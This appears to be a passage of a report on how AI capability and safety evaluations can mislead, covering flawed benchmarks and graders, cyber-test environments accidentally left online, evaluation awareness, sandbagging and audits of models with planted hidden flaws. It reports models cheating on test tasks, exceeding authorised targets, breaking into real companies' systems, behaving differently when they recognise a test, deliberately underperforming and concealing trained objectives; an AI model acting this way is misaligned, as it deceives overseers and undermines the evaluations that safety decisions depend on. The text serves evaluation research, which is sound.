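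A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for properties, such as personality, that they could not verify directly. An engineer who doubts a tank gauge can lower a tape measure into the tank, but there is no similarly direct way to check an AI's ability to automate research. People usually discover that an evaluation is faulty by examining its tasks and scoring, and even then they may not learn what the correct result would have been.

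The computer that runs a test can affect the score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, acknowledges that infrastructure may affect coding scores. The center's staff fixed several problems in their testing software, then checked their set-up by reproducing the scores reported for GPT-5.4. That check would reveal a fault in one set-up, but not a fault in the test both set-ups shared.

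### A review of 445 benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers design and justify benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an AI model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the property the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the paper's claims.

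| Part of the benchmark | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% of papers defined the property; 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks |
| Choice of tasks | 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used some |
| Scoring | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |
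| Claim | 53.4% of papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Contested definitions matter most for safety, because benchmarks of whether a model behaves as people intend are often meant to measure ideas with no agreed definition, such as "harmlessness". Two companies could both report good harmlessness scores after measuring different things.

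A test score can also depend on abilities the designers did not mean to measure. GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, is meant to test reasoning, but a model also has to understand the wording and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three failed. A right answer can mislead too, since models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included some of the originals.

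Some tests are valid only under the conditions they were written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle larger ones. The transmitter at Texas City had a similar weakness because it was calibrated for a much denser liquid than hot raffinate.

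The lack of statistics is easier to fix. Suppose that one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 84. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100) = about 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. The four-point lead is smaller than that, so it could easily be luck.

The review's figures are also uncertain. Two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review excluded benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the private tests on which developers base many safety decisions. The reviewers also counted papers that offered evidence of validity, not benchmarks that work, and a benchmark with no stated definition might still be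 good. Similarly, the auditors at Buncefield checked that safety systems existed, which did not show that the systems worked.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Designers should define precisely what the test measures, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose a representative set of tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, report statistical uncertainty, study the mistakes that models make, and explain why the test is a valid measure.

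### Graders that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report or request along with the project's code, and writes a code change. An automatic grader runs tests the model has not seen, which come from the human programmers' solution, and the model's code must pass them all.

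OpenAI had tried to make the marking fair by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out those with bad tests or vague descriptions. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

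- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three.
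- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best models were already at 80.9 percent, so the slowdown could have come largely from the benchmark.

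Models could exceed that ceiling, however, because they could pass a flawed test if they remembered the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained details from the software's published release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Unfair tests therefore lowered scores while remembered answers raised them, and a single percentage could not separate the two effects.

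OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249.

Models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been about 70 percent, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10 percent of the benchmark, or about a third of all the broken ones. Some broken tasks had such thin tests that an incomplete repair could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

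People read the SWE-bench score as a measure of the ability to repair software, but it partly reflected whether a model had made the same choices as the original programmer. The closest instrument fault is that of the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, whose label did not match what it measured. The comparison is loose, because the dark lamp gave no evidence about whether the valve had closed, whereas a model that could not program would still fail nearly every SWE-bench problem. Tests that check too little are closer to the rod test at Texas City, which passed an alarm without checking whether its float was buoyant.

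When a grader fails correct work, the model looks weaker than it is. This is the dangerous kind of error if a developer uses the score to decide on safeguards. Suppose a company will add stricter controls once a model can solve 70 percent of a set of tasks. If a model solves 75 percent but the grader wrongly fails one correct answer in six, the model scores 62.5 percent and the company does not add the controls.

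According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company fits safeguards to each model's abilities and treats the three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI has also acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. But the SWE-bench tests measure coding, which is only part of that case, and neither audit identified a wrong safeguard decision that resulted from a flawed score.

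When a test measures safe behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, the dangerous error is instead for the grader to pass too many responses, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Similar faults occur in the tasks that developers use to train models, where a grader's mistakes can also shape the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze on changes to the training tasks for its Claude models. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of the task environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

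### A time horizon beyond the test's range

A test made of easy tasks cannot distinguish a strong model from a very strong one, since both get everything right. METR's test has such a limit, like the span of a level transmitter. In January 2026, METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a skilled person at least eight hours, up from 14 (METR, 2026).

That June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

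| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | — |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

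Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated is open to objection. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The highest figure also suffers from the limited span. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes twice as long:

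odds of success = time horizon ÷ length of task

Suppose also that all 31 of the longest tasks take 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then complete about 13 of them, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours about 29. Doubling the horizon to 540 hours would add less than one task. The test can easily separate 11 hours from 270, but one lucky success could make a 270-hour model look like a 540-hour one. The slope and task length are invented, but any set of tasks stops distinguishing models once they complete nearly all of it.

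The 270-hour figure resembles the instruments at Three Mile Island that went visibly off-scale, because METR could see that it was far outside the reliable range. The 11.3-hour figure is more like the reading at Texas City. It came from the standard method and looked believable. If METR had published it alone, readers would not have known that another reasonable-sounding rule gave a result more than 20 times as high.

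The comparison with Texas City is still inexact. Investigators there could calculate the true liquid level and show the reading was wrong, but nobody knows GPT-5.6 Sol's true time horizon, so 11.3 hours may be about right. The spread in estimates also came mainly from a dispute over how to score cheating, which a longer set of tasks would not have settled. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the test conditions may also have contributed.

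### Test environments that were not isolated

To test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, companies give it a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a made-up organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They normally run the exercise without internet access so that the model cannot attack anyone real.

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of these environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude it had no internet access. Irregular, an outside testing company, had provided the environment. The two companies had misunderstood each other about how it was set up, and neither knew it was online. Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise.

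Other developers had used Irregular's environments as well:

- OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into a real website. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Willison (2026), the company said that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet". OpenAI attributed the access to a misconfiguration.
- Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026) the same month. Irregular called it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).
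- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported.

These environments were meant to be isolated from the internet but were actually connected to it. Anthropic's instructions to Claude described the intended setting, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed the order sent to the valve rather than its actual position. The comparison is loose because the light responded automatically to an electrical signal, whereas people wrote the instructions and could have tested the connection first. Anthropic accepted that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It later said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

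An open connection is also a silent failure, because nothing looks wrong until a model uses it. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident prompted it to search its records. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to the break-ins, about one in 23,500. The rate of misconfiguration may be higher, because other runs could have had a live connection that the model never used.

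One fault at one supplier affected four developers. Their cyber tests depended partly on the same environment, so they were not four separate pieces of evidence. Buncefield had a similar weakness because one contractor maintained both the gauge and the switch on Tank 912.

The misconfiguration could distort the results in two ways. A capture-the-flag grader checks for the hidden information, so it might fail a model that strayed outside the test and broke into a real company, even though the model had shown that it could break into a working system. The model's conduct is also hard to interpret, because someone reading the records could take the attack as recklessness or as obedience to instructions that described everything as a simulation. A larger problem, which tank gauges don't have, is how a model's beliefs about being tested affect its behaviour.

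Anthropic's interpretation changed within about a month. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, but by the end of August it said they reflected both. It thought the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and it criticised their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard Gemini's intrusions as misalignment, because the model stopped each time it realised that a system was real. Google also saw no need to disclose them publicly, since the companies had come to no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended. That is only partly convincing,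 because Gemini stopped after it had already got in, and the isolation of the test environment, which should have been the first check, had failed. ETV Bharat also said that Claude, unlike Gemini, had not stopped itself, but by Anthropic's account one of the three Claude models did.

Two other incidents that summer had different causes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, so the institute was not mistaken about the state of its environment. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping an isolated environment through an unknown software flaw. That environment really was isolated, but not securely enough to contain the models.

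According to CyberScoop, Irregular said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests. The company also said that no issues remained active, although its audit was still under way. A critic quoted by The Record objected that nothing in the company's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". Anthropic later searched its internal tests and found more misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

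### One line of evidence among several

Evaluators can fairly reply that they do not treat a score as proof. METR published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and warned readers not to rely on any of them. It based its safety judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

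Google DeepMind (2026), Google's AI laboratory, similarly says that results from models that have already seen the test questions "can only be trusted to an extent". It says it does not rely on internal testing alone, and it has begun a trial in which outside organisations test one of its models on confidential questions that the company cannot see.

METR gave its readers an error range and a warning about the limits of its measurement, which answers the charge that evaluators are naive about their instruments. The Texas City operator's screen showed a percentage with no error range and no warning that the reading was meaningless above nine feet.

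But several lines of evidence help only if they do not share the same faults. The other benchmark scores that METR considered came from OpenAI, and SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show that two coding benchmarks can have the same kinds of flaw. The gauge on Tank 912 was right nearly all the time but still misreported the level before the accident. Similarly, a long-term trend is useful for predicting how a typical new model will perform, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular model is not an exception.

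METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. But it also said the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

Warnings can also get lost when a developer turns a score into a decision. A model either reaches a safety threshold or does not, so the developer has to reduce an estimate of "5 to 40 hours" to a yes or a no. BP's managers lost information in a similar way when they combined safety reports for the chief executive.

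METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has since proposed wider assessments that cover a developer's internal incidents, how much AI is speeding up its research, and whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. Some of this evidence comes from what models do in ordinary use, so a fault in a benchmark would not affect it. Outside testers can collect it only if the developer agrees to give them access to its internal records.

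## Does the comparison hold when an AI system can recognise the test?

A tank fills the same way whether or not anyone is gauging it, but an AI model may recognise a test from its text and may then respond differently than it would to a real user. This is the most serious objection to comparing AI evaluations with plant instruments, because even an evaluation with fair tasks and an accurate grader could give a false reading.

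Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. It makes a test result misleading only if the system also changes its behaviour. A learner driver who notices the examiner but drives as usual still gets an accurate result. A change in behaviour can make the system look better or worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, compare this change to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they are being observed. They warn that a model may try harder to pass, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. In a test of ability, a model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

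Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2 percent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10 percent of those it classifies as real. The table shows what happens as the model gets better at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

| What the model takes for a test | Violations in tests | Violations in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tests and half of the real conversations (guessing) | 6% | 6% |
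| 80% of the tests and 20% of the real conversations | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 95% of the tests and 5% of the real conversations | 2.4% | 9.6% |

Between the last two rows, the test result improves by a third while real behaviour gets worse. A developer who relied on the test would release the worse version. But if the model broke the rule equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested, its ability to recognise tests would make no difference. The size of the problem therefore depends on how well models recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

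### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

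Developers more often count how many times a model writes, in its reasoning before an answer, that it may be in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI described an experimental training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training, according to Li and colleagues. These percentages come from different tests, so the gap between the two models means little.

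The increase does not seem to require new training material. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, compared two versions of an openly available model trained on the same data. One version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful answers, and it mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as the other.

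Recent system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's tests, describe the same trend. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced test awareness "significantly" more often than earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* reported that the related model Mythos 5 had significant rates of test awareness and did not always voice it.

Unstated awareness is harder to measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text) of six open models. A simple statistical probe separated test questions from real conversations in all six, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The probe may partly have picked up differences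 in style between exam questions and ordinary chat, so its scores do not prove that the models had drawn any conclusion about being tested.

Another experiment, *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, found much less hidden awareness. It used models that other researchers had trained to add optional labels to their code whenever they judged a task to be a test, so extra labels revealed recognition even if the model never mentioned it. The models normally mentioned it in nearly all such cases. Significant unstated awareness appeared when the experimenter told them to answer without reasoning first. The result is reassuring about these models, but commercial models do not have the artificial labelling habit that these had learned.

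### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can steer a model, which means altering its activations, to suppress its internal signs of being in a test, and then repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to passages quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some bad behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the people deploying the model, and the effects elsewhere were limited.

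Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggested. Or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would guard against real misuse, since a request for help with an obvious crime can look like a test whoever sends it. Steering cannot show which explanation is right, because it removes the suspicion either way.

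Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Mythos Preview. When it used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the model cooperated more with misuse but still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary of the system card in *Evaluation Awareness*. So awareness probably does not account for all of the improvement over those models. That inference is weaker if steering left some unstated awareness in place, as it seems to have done with Opus 4.6. With a later model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that suppressing awareness had a slightly larger effect on deception, which it still called modest.

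Studies by other groups disagree about how much awareness matters:

- Apollo Research and OpenAI inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, and this changed how often the model acted covertly, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).
- The same paper cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most.
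- Researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models state their awareness more often and that this inflates their measured safety, as Bharadwaj and Kirk report.

One reason for the disagreement may be that models interpret the purpose of a test in different ways. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of one open model, Qwen3-32B, on potentially harmful requests. When that reasoning treated the request as a test of instruction-following, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of the model's boundaries. A study that combined these two cases could find little overall effect even if each had a large one.

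OpenAI's latest results show how hard it is to interpret a good score when a model can recognise the test. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. That does not show that Astra would have exceeded its target if it had not reasoned about grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes reasoning about a grader from "oversight gaming", which means acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The company also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is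 reliable in other settings.

On 28 September 2026 AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported that in its own simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests were different, so both results may be correct. Evaluation awareness could explain either result, since a model might behave well when it recognises a trap and badly when it recognises a simulation. But because evaluation awareness could explain both good and bad behaviour, it is a weak explanation without evidence of what the model believed in each test.

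Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model's responses mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### Deliberate underperformance

Like a grader that fails correct work, sandbagging makes a model look weaker than it is and could lead a developer to leave out safeguards. The developer cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or is holding back.

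Most of the evidence concerns models that researchers have told to underperform. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models can sometimes do this when prompted. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on instruction without its monitors noticing. Neither result shows that models underperform on their own initiative.

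Auditors have had partial success in catching deliberate underperformance. In the trial round of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team spent 40 person-hours examining five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team correctly cleared the three honest models, but called its best evidence against one of the other two "suspicious but not conclusive".

### Volkswagen's emissions software

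Volkswagen's diesel cars are an earlier example of a machine that recognised its test. The company sold them in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during those tests. The cars met the legal limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Yacobucci, 2015).

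The evidence came from measuring the cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment on roads in California, including one that was also tested over nearly 4,000 kilometres of mostly motorway driving, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The findings led regulators to open an investigation that eventually uncovered the software.

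A car whose software recognised the laboratory test would pass just as a clean car would, so a pass was no evidence that the car ran clean on the road (a likelihood ratio of 1), even if the equipment measured the exhaust perfectly. Repeating the same test more often or with better sensors would not have helped. The researchers had to change the conditions that the software relied on to recognise the test.

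Volkswagen's software is a closer match for evaluation awareness than any of the tank gauges, but people designed it to behave differently during tests. AI developers do not appear to have built test recognition into their models on purpose. Heidari and colleagues found that two models already distinguished internally between tests and real conversations before their developer trained them to act as assistants. Investigators therefore cannot expect to find a piece of code that switches the behaviour on.

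The car's software also tied its behaviour directly to recognising a test, but in AI models the two can vary independently, according to research by Nayan and colleagues cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Proving that a model recognises tests therefore does not show that its results are false.

### No tape measure and no identical units

Even if a model never recognised a test, its results would be harder to check than a tank gauge's readings. An operator can check a gauge by measuring the level in the tank with a tape, but there is no agreed way to measure an AI system's safety directly.

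Observing a model in something like its normal work is probably the closest substitute. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the flagging system is itself an instrument, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, the lower count could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. BP's injury rate was ambiguous in the same way because injuries were underreported.

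Engineers can also learn how often an instrument fails by studying many identical ones. A company with 50 level switches that each fail on average once in 25 years should see about 20 failures in a decade, enough for a useful estimate. If the manufacturer changed the design every two months, the company would expect an average of only a third of a failure between changes, and the earlier records might not apply to the new design.

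AI models do change that quickly. Claude Opus 5, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), came out about two months after Opus 4.8. The evaluations change too. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not directly comparable, and it updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations within three weeks of publishing the model's card.

AI developers have one advantage because they can run the same model thousands of times in a few days. These runs can give a precise failure rate for that model under test conditions, but they cannot provide years of experience in real use. Unlike a thousand separate switches, a thousand copies of one model all share any fault in its training.

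### Results that do not depend on the model's cooperation

Some properties of AI systems are easier to check than safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a security test. Other engineers can verify that the flaws exist, and a model cannot fake them by recognising the test. Astra also could not have remembered them from published reports, as it may have done on an older benchmark where it scored 100 percent.

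Success on such a test is much stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. If a capable model solves a task 80 percent of the time and an incapable one 0.1 percent of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 800, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2. If a capable model would deliberately fail half of the attempts it would otherwise solve, a success still multiplies the odds by 400, but a failure multiplies them by only 0.6. Sandbagging therefore weakens a reassuring result (a failure) much more than an alarming one (a success).

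Many false readings also do not depend on the model reacting to the test. The faulty tests in SWE-bench rejected correct repairs, and Irregular's environments were connected to the internet. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because staff had misconfigured the evaluation.

Measurements of evaluation awareness have ordinary instrument faults too. Li and colleagues found that the model writing the replies accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed, because every judge rated conversations with some models as more natural. They also found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability to recognise tests. Researchers could correct both faults without knowing whether any model changes its behaviour during a test.

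Researchers can sometimes check whether awareness of being tested explains a result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints about what someone wanted, and found a difference between hints from users and hints from software tools. On 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5 percent of responses mentioned a test in any condition. Excluding the responses that mentioned a test did not remove the difference, which grew slightly on some models. This check could not rule out awareness that the models did not put into words.

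## Which checks on plant instruments can be applied to AI evaluations?

A technician who doubts a high-level switch can raise real liquid to it and see whether it trips. Similarly, AI testers can build a model with a known flaw, which laboratory scientists would call a positive control, and see whether their tests detect the flaw.

### Planting a known flaw

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit weaknesses in its own scoring system and to conceal this. Four teams examined the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them identified it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

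Human audits like this are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 flaws, such as cheating on impossible programming problems or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each flaw into models using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

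The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about its flaw. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Audits that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of another auditing program's tests | 30.9% |
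| Conversation, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the flaw in 42 percent of audits, although it had ten guesses and, unlike a real auditor, knew that there was a flaw to find.

All 56 models were flawed, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would accuse a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did include honest models, and its auditors cleared all three in the trial round, but three are too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the best tool wrongly accused 10 percent of sound models, a clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.47. Someone who had thought a model 20 percent likely to be flawed should then lower that estimate to about 10 percent, which is useful but well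 short of clearing the model.

### What a perfect score on planted flaws would prove

Suppose that a test catches every one of n planted flaws. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of such a perfect score is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 percent of the time is therefore

95% upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted flaws, all caught | The miss rate could still be as high as |
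|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

In Anthropic's 2025 test, three of four teams found the flaw, so by the same reasoning the miss rate could be as high as 75 percent. All four teams examined the same model, so that figure applies only to this flaw and doesn't show how many other kinds teams would miss.

The number n should count separate flaws. The 56 AuditBench models contain only 14 different behaviours, with four versions of each. If the four versions are about equally easy to catch, then for an agent that caught the flaw in all 56 models, 19 percent is a fairer upper bound on the miss rate than the 5 percent obtained by counting every model.

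Repeating an audit also helps less when a flaw is hard to find. If every flaw had a 35.5 percent chance of discovery in each audit, four audits would find 83 percent of them. But in one of the models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the flaw by conversation alone in one of 16 audits. At that rate, four audits would have a 23 percent chance of finding it.

The bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones. If testers plant 60 flaws of one kind and catch them all, but half of the flaws in real models are of another kind that the test never catches, the true miss rate is at least 50 percent. The rod test at Texas City would have caught jammed switches but not a hole in a float. Someone who understands the device has to judge which kinds of flaw the test can catch, because the statistical calculation can't show this.

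AuditBench shows that success in finding flaws depends heavily on the kind of flaw. The best tool found 86.6 percent of flaws in models that learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confessing them. In models that learned them from demonstrations and had the stronger training, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A company that tested its auditors only on the first group would have badly overestimated them.

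Sheshadri and colleagues trained each flaw into their models deliberately and narrowly, so they warn that all of these flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They do not know which of their training methods, if any, best imitates a flaw that a future model might develop by accident.

### Giving a grader known answers

Testers can check a grader by giving it answers that they already know to be right or wrong. They need both kinds, because a grader that passes everything would do perfectly on the right ones. The results give two rates: s, the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and f, the share of wrong answers that it passes. Testers can then correct a model's score:

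true success rate = (score − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a grader passes 90 of 100 correct answers and 5 of 100 wrong ones, a model that scores 62 percent has probably solved 67 percent of the tasks ((0.62 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)).

The choice of known answers matters as much as their number. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified came from the human programmers' own repairs, so those repairs would pass almost by definition, and testing the grader with them alone would have revealed no problem. To expose the flaw that OpenAI eventually found, testers would have needed a second correct repair from someone who had not seen the first.

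AuditBench included a simple check of this kind. A grader model scored how strongly each target showed its planted behaviour, then scored the original model, before any flaw was trained in, in the same way. Every flawed model scored higher than the original. This is good evidence that the grader was responding to the behaviour, but it does not give an error rate for individual answers.

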